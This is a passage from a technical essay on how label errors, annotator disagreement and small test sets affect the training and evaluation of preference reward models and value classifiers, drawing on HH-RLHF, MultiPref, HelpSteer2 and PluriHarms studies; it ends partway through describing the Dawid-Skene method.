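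*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) measured how much this matters for a related task, recognising emotions in text. The main dataset has about 3.4 annotators per comment. Inoshita split each comment's annotators into two groups and used one to estimate the ceiling and the other to test the classifier. Using the same votes for both would make the comparison circular, because the ceiling would fit the votes' random errors.

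The division solved that problem, but the ceiling still depended heavily on the statistical method. The classifier was wrong about 39% of the time with seven emotion categories. One method implied that 38% of this error was unavoidable, so a perfect classifier would be right about 85% of the time. Other methods implied a share of up to 103%, which would mean the classifier had already slightly exceeded the ceiling. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable.

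Inoshita treats a classifier score above the estimated ceiling as a warning, not as evidence of superhuman performance. The ceiling may be too low, test labels may have leaked into training, or the ceiling and the score may refer to different targets. The ceiling for matching one random annotator, for example, differs from the ceiling for matching a majority vote, as in the travel example. In preference data, shared mistakes could also explain such a score.

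These labels were for emotions, not choices between replies, so the exact range doesn't carry over to HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF has only one choice per pair, which gives even less information about how often people would disagree, so any single figure for the highest score its labels allow depends mostly on assumptions.

### What wrong labels do to training

Wrong labels in the training data also affect what a classifier learns, though often less than one might expect. A model trained on many people's choices can become more accurate than a typical person, because mistakes in different directions partly cancel out. For example, Bai and colleagues' reward model scored 86% on the separate comparisons, where people averaged 75%.

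In 2024, Shen and colleagues tested this tolerance by reversing some of the labels in four preference datasets. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and accuracy held up fairly well until they had reversed 30% to 40% of the labels. With 30% reversed, models trained on HH-RLHF kept between 78.9% and 92.7% of their original accuracy.

These percentages make the results look better than they are because they include the 50% accuracy that guessing would achieve. If a reward model with an original accuracy of 70% keeps 92.7% of that, it scores about 65% and has lost a quarter of its lead over guessing. If it keeps 78.9%, it scores about 55% and has lost nearly three quarters of its lead. A model that had learned nothing would score 50%, which is still 71% of the original accuracy. The best of the four results on HH-RLHF also came from Llama 2 Chat, whose developers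 had already used part of HH-RLHF to train it.

Random reversals do limited damage because they don't change which answer is more common. Suppose annotators prefer replies of a certain kind 80% of the time. After a random 30% of labels are reversed, they appear to prefer those replies 62% of the time. The preference looks weaker but still favors the same replies, so a model with enough examples can still learn it.

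A classifier trained on noisier labels will be less confident. Shen and colleagues found that predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they reversed more labels, and did so sooner for HH-RLHF than for most of the other datasets. They suggest that HH-RLHF may have contained more wrong labels to begin with. If 24.5% of its labels were already wrong, as in the equal-accuracy case, reversing 30% at random would make about 40% of them wrong.

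Lower confidence can also make a model look better calibrated. On the UltraFeedback dataset, reversing 30% of the labels reduced the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, because the original model was overconfident and the reversed labels made its predictions less confident. A developer who looked only at calibration might conclude that the reversed labels had improved the model.

How much label error a model can tolerate also depends on the kind of error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on comparisons with seven levels, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". The model learns the score gaps that separate the levels. The researchers corrupted the labels in two ways and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The model trained on the original labels averaged 0.843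 on that benchmark.

The first test moved labels up or down by one level. Even when every label was moved, the average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846. The second test replaced labels with random ones. The model did as well as before with 25% of labels replaced, and it still learned something useful with 50% replaced.

The result with every label changed is less surprising than it sounds, because moving a label by one level can turn "better" into "slightly better", or a slight preference into a tie, but can't reverse a preference. Random replacement is also milder than reversal, because only three of the seven levels favour the other reply, so a random label reverses a preference three times in seven. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses about 21% of preferences, fewer than the 30% reversed in Shen and colleagues' test. HH-RLHF records only which reply the worker chose, so a mistake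 there always reverses the preference.

A more realistic test would put most of the mistakes on close pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) did this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a large reward model in place of human annotators. In the clean version of the labels, the reply that the large model scored higher always won. In the noisy version, they drew the winner at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. A reply scored 0.2 points lower won about 45% of the time, and one scored 3 points lower won about 5% of the time. The random draws changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels.

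They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies. The large model then scored the picks. With M comparisons, the improvement over an average reply closely followed the curve:

improvement = c + b√(log M)

Here c and b are constants fitted to the results. The curve rises slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 6,000 brings about 40% of the gain from increasing it from 600 to 300,000.

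The same kind of curve fit the results with noisy labels, but less closely. For the smallest reward model, it accounted for 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. Aouad and colleagues suspect that more comparisons are needed before random mistakes average out and the pattern becomes clear. This is consistent with their theory, which predicts the same growth with noisy labels, but only once there are enough comparisons.

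A good fit shows that performance keeps growing in the same way, but label errors can still lower it, because two curves can have the same shape at different heights. The smallest training set is also a poor model of a small human dataset, because its 600 comparisons came from only two prompts, with 300 pairs of replies each.

### Why a few hundred labels are more fragile

The experiments that found the greatest tolerance for label errors used thousands of labels or more, and many of those labels were redundant. Shen and colleagues found that models needed only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF to reach 95% of their full accuracy. The full dataset could therefore lose a lot of information before accuracy fell sharply, whereas a developer with 300 labels does not have this redundancy.

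A label error rate of e multiplies the apparent strength of a pattern by 1 − 2e. The number of examples needed to detect a weak pattern grows with the inverse square of its apparent strength. For weak patterns, n labels with this error rate are therefore about as useful as n(1 − 2e)² correct ones.

| Wrong labels | Value of 500 labels, in correct labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 320 |
| 20% | 180 |
| 24.5% | 130 |
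| 30% | 80 |
| 40% | 20 |

If the crowdworkers were right 75.5% of the time and made independent mistakes, the 500 HH-RLHF pairs used for Galatolo and Beloucif's probes held about as much information as 130 correctly labeled ones. This may partly explain why the same method did better on datasets with more consistent labels.

In a small dataset, most labels can also favour the worse kind of reply by chance. Suppose that when only one of two replies admits uncertainty, that reply is better 60% of the time, and that a developer has 50 such pairs. With correct labels, there is about a 6% chance that most labels favour the other reply. If 30% of labels are wrong, the chance rises to about 24%, and the classifier may then learn to penalise honesty about uncertainty. With 5,000 such pairs, the chance is negligible in both cases.

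Real classifiers learn many patterns at once, which makes the problem worse. A linear probe that fits several hundred labels perfectly also fits the wrong ones, and it cannot distinguish a rare pattern from a few labeling mistakes. In a large dataset, correctly labeled examples of the same pattern would usually outweigh the mistakes.

More labels don't help when labellers share a mistaken preference, such as the one for broken links. None of these three experiments tested this case, because the researchers reversed labels at random, replaced or shifted them regardless of what the replies contained, or drew them from a formula that favours the better reply. Their results therefore support only the claim that classifiers can tolerate careless mistakes.

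A developer with a few hundred labels can measure the effect of careless mistakes by reversing a random 10% of the training labels, retraining the classifier and testing it on the original held-out pairs. The developer repeats this many times, reversing different labels each time. If accuracy barely changes, a few more careless mistakes would probably do little harm. If accuracy drops by several points or varies widely between runs, having a second person check the existing labels may help more than collecting new ones.

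## Disagreement and unstable answers

A second person checking the labels will sometimes prefer the other reply, though neither person has made a mistake. The corrections for label errors assume that one reply in every pair is better, so they treat any disagreement as an error. When preferences differ, a classifier can lose a point for ranking a pair the way many people would.

### Why two people choose differently

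Suppose two annotators compare two answers to the question about ibuprofen. One picks a two-line answer, and the other picks a longer one that explains the risks. Perhaps one values speed and the other values detail. Perhaps both would rather receive the longer answer, but one took "more helpful" in the instructions to mean "easier to act on". Or perhaps one has no settled preference and would pick the other answer tomorrow. All three cases produce the same data, one vote for each answer.

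Each cause of disagreement needs its own remedy and its own test. Clearer instructions help when people read the question differently, but not when they want different things. If someone would give a different answer tomorrow, today's answer is weak evidence of their values.

A developer can find people without a settled preference by showing them the same pair again. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. In its example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The paper suggests 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which gives only a rough estimate. If an annotator makes the same choice on 80% of 20 repeated pairs, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Someone who guesses will repeat about half of their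 choices. The developer can also change the order of the replies or the wording of the instructions to test whether a change that shouldn't matter alters the preference.

If people want different things, each person's past answers should predict their future ones. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained language models to predict a person's ratings with and without examples of that person's earlier ratings. The examples improved predictions on all four large datasets, which covered opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. Demographic details helped much less, except that political affiliation predicted answers to an opinion survey. The evidence on choices between chatbot replies is weaker because that dataset had only about 8,000 choices and gave noisier results.

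However, predictable answers don't show that people want different things, because they may be reading the question differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would also answer predictably and pass a repeat test. To check for different readings, a developer can ask the same annotators narrower questions, such as which reply is more informative, which is easier to act on and which they would rather receive. If they disagreed about which reply is "more helpful" but agree about which they would rather receive, the wording caused the disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing annotators, or checking whether people from two groups who give similar ratings overall still differ on particular items.

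Different readings are a particular risk for value classifiers because people can understand the name of a value differently. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), 1,079 people rated social media posts on how strongly they expressed each of 19 values. For a post saying that not all disabilities are visible, annotators agreed that it expressed universal concern and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. The researchers adjusted a classifier to each person using a few of that person's labels. Its predictions correlated with the person's ratings 66% more strongly than other people's ratings did, and 28% more strongly than the consensus did. Much of the disagreement was therefore predictable, though this doesn't show whether people differed in how they understood "humility" or the post itself.

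### What divides annotators

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the causes of disagreement in two datasets with several annotators per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators who could choose either reply or call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators who scored both replies from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different replies, unless all of them had only slight preferences or saw a tie. Preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one reply while others strongly preferred the other.

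The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs that annotators disagreed on most, so a classifier tested on it is tested on easier and more uniform judgements than the full set the annotators made.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
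|---|---|---|
| The request has more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the reply is | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
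| Errors or invented facts in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, one MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagreed on whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one. A preference for long replies therefore reflects how much detail an individual wants as well as a bias that annotators share.

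Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from people's individual preferences rather than from annotators' mistakes. The disagreement rates alone don't establish this. If four annotators each made independent mistakes on 10% of pairs, at least one would differ from the others on about 34% of pairs. The conclusion depends on how the researchers read the replies. When three of the researchers labelled the causes of disagreement in 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately.

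They also read only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Most pairs of replies differ in length or format, including many on which annotators agree, so finding such a difference doesn't prove it caused the disagreement. Asking the same annotators again would help, because careless mistakes should usually disappear the second time, leaving differences in taste such as a preference for short answers. Even so, the examples make it hard to believe that one reply is always better and everyone who chose the other was wrong.

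### Models that stay confident when people split

Many developers combine several annotators' choices into one majority label before training, so a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's scores. The model's scores for two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on which was better, 1.34 when annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most annotators saw a tie.

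Training on each annotator's label separately should in principle teach a model to give small score gaps to pairs that divide people. If 60% of people choose A, for example, the Bradley-Terry formula fits their choices best with a gap of about 0.4. But to give similarly small gaps to new pairs, the model has to predict from the text which ones will divide people, and the models Zhang and colleagues trained this way did not predict this.

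A small gap between two replies could mean that nobody sees much difference between them, or that half the annotators strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. To separate these cases, the researchers trained a model to predict two numbers for each reply, an average score μ and a standard deviation σ for how widely people's scores vary. The model treats a difference of less than 0.5 points between two replies as a tie and a difference of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. It learns to predict the share of annotators who will give each answer.

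Suppose A's average score is 0.2 points above B's. If the score difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that about 65% of annotators will call a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. With the same average gap but a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that 20% will call a tie, 26% will strongly prefer A and 20% will strongly prefer B.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each model detects divided pairs. AUROC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more likely to divide people than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For an ordinary reward model, the researchers treated a small score gap as the sign of a divided pair.

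| Model | MultiPref pair accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 pair accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and standard deviation | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On each dataset, the best model that predicts a distribution beats the better Bradley-Terry model by about 0.16 in AUROC. This is a real improvement, but the model still doesn't detect disagreement reliably. Even with an AUROC of 0.648, it wrongly orders a pair that annotators disagreed on and a pair they agreed on about 35% of the time. Pair accuracy barely changed when the model learned averages and standard deviations, so a developer who looked only at pair accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer the model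 that detects disagreement better.

Labels from an AI judge can hide the same disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and in 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed. When annotators were divided between a reply that complied with a risky request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A dataset labelled by this judge would look consistent, but a classifier that prefers refusals would lose points on pairs where people disagree.

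### People who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to argue that developers should check whether answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question, months apart, were almost unrelated. He called such answers non-attitudes, because people give them to be cooperative without holding an opinion. Other researchers found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever they notice, so changing a question's wording can change the answer.

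Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two datasets that use a scale of about 100 points. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful requests are. In PRISM, they found 136 cases where one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to nearly identical material, or about 20% of the similar pairs they examined.

That rate is probably too high. Only 65 of the 136 cases involved the same reply, and people can reasonably give different scores to different replies. The strictest filter, which required the same prompt, reply and model, left 44 cases. The researchers classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as signs of confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled opinion. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another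 gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that large reversals happen but not how often. The classification also depends on judgement. The researchers counted all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because they couldn't think of a preference that such content might express.

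PluriHarms compared ratings of requests that meant the same thing in different words. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The comparison used only three pairs of requests, and one researcher decided that they were equivalent. In one pair, about finding weaknesses in an app, only one request included the words "without exploiting them", so some annotators may have had a good reason to rate the two differently.

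### The case for and against removing inconsistent annotators

For a broader measure, the researchers grouped PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm. They then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of the person's ratings in random groups of the same size

A ratio of 0.5 means that a person's ratings vary half as much within a theme as among randomly chosen requests. A ratio near 1 means that they vary about as much in both cases.

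Annotators with higher ratios, who were less consistent, gave lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65). When Ghafouri and colleagues split annotators at the median ratio, the more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about half that difference, or 6.6 points.

In the researchers' simulated panels of five annotators, filtering also reversed the majority decision on whether a request was harmful for a reported 18.6% of requests. Their appendix lists 17 reversals when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms contains 150 requests, so the published percentage appears to combine the two counts. Removing only the less consistent annotators would reverse about 11%.

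This filter may remove people with permissive views along with people who answer at random. The inconsistency ratio doesn't require anyone to answer the same question twice. Suppose one annotator rates every question about self-injury 90. Another rates most of them 20 because they seem to come from people seeking safety, but rates two alarming ones 90. The second annotator's ratings vary more within the theme, but that person may give exactly the same ratings next month. Removing such people would unintentionally make the dataset's standard of harm stricter.

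Ghafouri and colleagues address this objection only indirectly. They warn that filtering can discard valid answers and suggest giving inconsistent annotators less weight as a milder alternative. They leave open whether either approach would improve a reward model. They also found that age, education, political views, religion and other traits barely predicted inconsistency. This makes it less likely that the filter removes one demographic group, but it could still remove permissive annotators, who had higher ratios whatever their background. A test with repeated questions would be fairer, because a permissive annotator with stable views would pass it.

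Another objection is that inconsistent answers are ordinary noise, which training already allows for. Economists explain why people's choices vary with random-utility models, such as the Bradley-Terry model. In these models, a person places a stable average value on each option, but the value varies randomly around that average each time they choose. Someone who picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday may value them almost equally, and averaging enough of their answers would show which one they value more.

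The researchers reply that the variation is often systematic. Random noise cancels out across many answers, but the effect of a phrase does not if it pushes most people in the same direction. They are open to noise models that include such effects. They also doubt that inattention explains the results, because PluriHarms had excluded people who failed attention checks, and the remaining annotators could tell clearly harmful requests from harmless ones.

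Their data give some support to both sides. For the two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. Individual changes almost cancelled out, as a random-utility model predicts. For the two reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted the ratings of the group as a whole. More annotators would make the first pair of averages more precise but wouldn't remove the 15-point difference in the second.

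### Hidden context and the Borda count

People can produce misleading comparisons even when their preferences are stable and they understand the question in the same way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, including who the annotator is, what they need and which criterion they apply.

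Suppose people ask an assistant what to take for a headache. Reply A recommends ibuprofen, and reply B does the same but adds a warning for people who take blood pressure medicine. The 60% of users who take no other medicine value A at 1.0 and B at 0.9, because the warning slightly distracts them. The other 40% take blood pressure medicine and value A at 0 and B at 1.0.

- A's average value is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60.
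- B's average value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.94.

Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, although B has a much higher average benefit. An outcome classifier that correctly estimates average benefit scores B higher, so the test counts it as wrong in 60% of these comparisons. If the dataset contains only the majority label, the test counts it as wrong every time. No annotator has made a mistake, so correcting label errors wouldn't help.

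The comparison records which reply each person prefers, but not by how much. Anthropic left the weakest preferences out of HH-RLHF, so if the 60% who prefer A in this example had marked their preference as the weakest, only comparisons favouring B would remain. Choosing which comparisons to keep can therefore reverse the result.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard preference learning ranks three or more replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how many others it beats. Here a reply's score is its average share of wins against the other replies. Suppose reply C tells everyone to speak to a pharmacist before taking anything, and annotators compare each pair equally often.

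| Reply | Value to 60% of users | Value to 40% of users | Average value | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 70% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 20% |

Adding a third option, C, can reverse a model's ranking of A and B even when people's preferences between A and B stay the same. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, and B always beats C. If each pair is compared equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons overall and A wins 60%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on all three pairs therefore ranks B above A, while one trained only on A and B ranks A above B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as A does here.

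In this example the Borda count happens to favour the reply with the highest average value, but it often won't. Let u(a, z) be the value of reply a to a person in context z, and let F_z(v) be the share of replies that this person values below v. The two ways of scoring a reply are:

average value = the average of u(a, z) over all contexts

Borda count = the average of F_z(u(a, z)) over all contexts

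The Borda count replaces each value with its rank. For someone who considers most replies about equally good, a reply that is slightly better than the rest gets nearly the same score as one that is vastly better, so intense preferences lose some weight. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a minority of low-income students care strongly about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, and preference learning gives their needs too little weight.

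Averaging values across people assumes that one person's 1.0 means the same as another's. This assumption is reasonable when the comparison is between a health risk and a slight distraction, but it is harder to defend when one person loves poetry and another finds it tiresome.

### What the classifier should match

When people disagree, a developer has to decide what counts as a correct answer. The table uses two replies, A and B, to show how a perfect model would answer under three possible targets.

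| Target | Correct answer | What the test rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A | Agreeing with the larger group, however small its lead |
| Distribution of labels | 60% choose A and 40% choose B | Predicting how people divide |
| Each group separately | A for people who take no other medicine, B for people who take blood pressure medicine | Predicting what a particular person needs |

The majority label is the easiest target to use with pair accuracy, and it suits questions where people mostly agree. But it gives developers no reason to avoid a reply that is useless or dangerous to 40% of users. Accuracy on majority labels can also look high because the model has learned the tastes of the largest group.

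A developer who chooses to predict the distribution of preferences needs a score other than pair accuracy. If 60% of people prefer A, a model that gives A a 60% chance and one that gives it a 95% chance have the same pair accuracy, because both favour A. The average logarithmic penalty is lower for the more accurate prediction, at 0.67 for the first model and 1.23 for the second. Predicting the distribution lets a developer send divisive cases to a person or have the assistant ask which kind of answer the user wants. But the distribution doesn't record how much each person gains or loses, so it can't show that B has the higher average value.

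The group target allows A to be best for some people and B for others, but the developer has to know which groups matter. Sorensen and colleagues used value profiles to group people. These are short descriptions of a person's values that a language model infers from their earlier ratings. Assigning people to just two groups kept 60% of the useful information about individual raters in a toxicity dataset and 51% in the opinion survey. In both datasets, these groups predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. Using a few groups worked less well for moral judgements and hate speech, where the differences between people were harder to summarise.

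This approach requires several answers from each person and a record of who gave them. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure* (2026) argues that pooled comparisons can't reveal both the size of each group and what its members prefer, however many comparisons there are. For example, one label per pair can't show whether 60% of people always choose A or everyone chooses A 60% of the time, because A wins 60% of the time in both cases.

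### Learning how much opinions vary

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) offers a method for the distribution target. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) start from the same idea as Zhang and colleagues, a model that predicts an average score r and a standard deviation s for each reply. The chance that a person prefers A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

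Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the standardised gap into a probability. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't determine r and s. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged, so a standard deviation of 2 has no fixed meaning.

They solve this by adding two labels, called anchors, for each single reply. One records whether the reply is above a low standard of quality, and the other whether it is above a high standard. Let the low standard be 0 and the high standard be 1. Suppose 84% of judgements place a reply above 0 and 50% place it above 1. A normal distribution fits these figures only if its average and standard deviation are both 1. If 69% of judgements place a second reply above 0 and 50% place it above 1, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2, which means that people disagree more about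 the second reply even though it is just as good on average.

The new model learned from the shares of annotators who chose each reply, together with the anchors, which came from an existing reward model or a language model judge. With MultiPref as training data and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, it reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model and 73.2% for a model that learned averages and standard deviations without anchors. On PPE-P, another preference benchmark, the new model scored 58.2%, below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%.

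It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from modelling disagreement. The anchors gave the new model information about quality from a strong outside model, but the main comparison models did not get this information. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same anchors would be a fairer comparison.

Predicting the spread can still help with choosing a reply. Fang and colleagues ranked replies by a low point in the predicted distribution instead of the average, which penalises replies whose value is uncertain. A separate reward model scored the replies chosen this way higher than those chosen by the average. In the headache example, this rule would favour B, because its value never falls below 0.9, while A is worthless to 40% of users.

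The predicted standard deviation may not measure human disagreement, though. Each anchor in these experiments came from one model's score for the reply, so part of the standard deviation may reflect how hard that score was to predict. A developer who wants to measure how much people differ should collect anchors from several people.

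## What a small or thinly labelled test set can show

Asking several people about every pair is expensive, so developers usually test a classifier on fewer labels than they would like. If the test set has too few pairs, the score depends heavily on which ones were sampled. When each pair has only one label, as in HH-RLHF, developers can't see where a labeller made a mistake or where others would have disagreed, however many pairs there are. Even a very large dataset may contain few pairs that are relevant to the value the classifier should detect.

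### Margins of error for pair accuracy

If the test pairs are a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a pair accuracy a measured on n pairs is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

| Test pairs | Margin at 62% | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 points | 52.5% to 71.5% |
| 500 | 4.3 points | 57.7% to 66.3% |
| 2,000 | 2.1 points | 59.9% to 64.1% |
| 8,000 | 1.1 points | 60.9% to 63.1% |

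Halving the margin requires four times as many pairs. With 100 pairs, a score of 62% is good evidence that the classifier beats guessing, but its score on the full dataset could easily be 55% or 70%. To have an 80% chance of a result clearly above 50%, a classifier that would score 62% on the full dataset needs about 135 test pairs, and one that would score 55% needs about 780. If many pairs are ties, the formula slightly overstates the margin, because ties count as half points, which vary less than wins and losses.

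A developer who wants to know which of two classifiers is better should test both on the same pairs, because the pairs they rank the same way cancel out. Let D be the share of pairs they rank differently and g the gap between their accuracies. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about:

pairs needed = 7.85 × D / g²

If the classifiers rank 30% of pairs differently and one is 5 points more accurate, the developer needs about 940 perfectly labelled pairs to detect the gap. Dorner and Hardt (2024) show in *Don't Label Twice* that independent label errors shrink the expected gap from g to (1 − 2e)g, where e is the share of wrong labels. Label errors don't change how often the classifiers disagree, so the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². If 24.5% of labels are wrong, as in the equal-accuracy case for HH-RLHF, the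 developer needs about 3.8 times as many pairs, or 3,600.

### A few relevant pairs among thousands

A large test set can contain few pairs that test a particular value. GPT-4 Turbo's labels imply that at most about 10% of HH-RLHF pairs contain one honest and one dishonest reply. Suppose the true share is 5%, so a test set of 8,000 pairs contains 400 such pairs. An honesty classifier that matches the annotator on 80% of those and guesses on the rest scores 51.5% overall, with a margin of 1.1 points, which looks barely better than chance. On the 400 relevant pairs alone, it scores 80% with a margin of about 4 points, which is strong evidence that it has learned something. A test set of 500 pairs would contain only 25 relevant ones, and the margin on those would be 16 points.

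The developer therefore has to find the relevant pairs without looking at the recorded choice or the classifier's scores. For example, keeping only the pairs on which the classifier is confident would raise its accuracy even if those pairs had nothing to do with honesty.

### The margin on the 63% agreement rate

The label error rate of 24.5% is an estimate from a small sample. It comes from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, which Bai and colleagues measured on about 320 examples. With a margin of error of 5.3 points, the agreement rate on the whole test set could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 68%.

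This uncertainty affects every later calculation. If the two groups were equally accurate, the ceiling lies between about 70% and 80%. Kirin's linear probe scored 61.5%, but its true accuracy lies between 69% and 79%. The developer comparing two classifiers might need 2,600 pairs or 6,100.

These ranges cover only random variation in which examples were sampled. They don't allow for the possibility that the researchers were more accurate than the crowdworkers, or that the 320 examples were unusually hard, as Bai and colleagues suspected. Agreement also depends on which prompts are in the sample. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a modest change in the mix of inputs can expose much more disagreement if it puts more weight on inputs on which labellers disagree. An agreement rate measured on conversations from 2022 therefore may not hold for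 other prompts.

A second label on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs would reduce the margin of error on the agreement rate to about 2 percentage points. If the rate were still 63%, the equal-accuracy ceiling would be between about 73% and 77.5%.

### What a second label or a repeated question adds

An agreement rate measures how often two labels for the same pair match, so a dataset with only one label per pair contains no information about it, however many pairs it has. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) proves a similar result for comment threads: a validation that never labels two comments from the same unit can't give an unbiased estimate of any quantity that involves the product of two such labels.

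Having a second annotator label the same pairs measures how often people agree, and showing each person the same pairs again helps explain why they disagree. Suppose two annotators agree on 63% of pairs, and each repeats their earlier choice on 90%. If a person slips at random on a share s of pairs, they repeat their choice with probability s² + (1 − s)², so s is about 5%. If slips were the only cause of disagreement, the two annotators would also agree on 90% of pairs. Most of their disagreement must therefore come from stable differences between them, such as taste, their reading of the instructions or a mistaken belief. If each person repeated only 63% of their choices, slips and unsettled preferences could explain all the disagreement.

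Labelling the same comparisons again can't expose a consistent mistake that all the labellers share. For example, the crowdworkers preferred replies with broken links, and only someone who clicks on the links will notice the mistake.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers review each other's conversations and rate the choices between replies, but agreement was a poor guide to a worker's quality. Workers who discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to tell apart, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the annotator was careless. The models also changed often, so scores from different weeks weren't comparable.

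### Estimating each annotator's accuracy

With three or more annotators on the same pairs, a developer can estimate how accurate each one is without knowing any correct answers. Let p₁ be the first annotator's accuracy and c₁ = 2p₁ − 1, and let A₁₂ be the rate at which the first two annotators agree. If their mistakes are independent, 2A₁₂ − 1 = c₁c₂, and so:

c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

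Suppose the first annotator agrees with the second on 74% of pairs and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. Then c₁² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so the first annotator is 90% accurate. The second is 80% accurate and the third is 70% accurate.

The calculation needs many pairs. With 320, the 62% has a margin of error of about 5 points. Raising that figure alone to the top of its range lowers the first annotator's estimated accuracy to 83%, and lowering it to the bottom pushes the estimate above 100%, which is impossible.

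The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979. It allows for many annotators who each label only some of the items:

1. Start with a guess at each correct answer, such as the majority vote.
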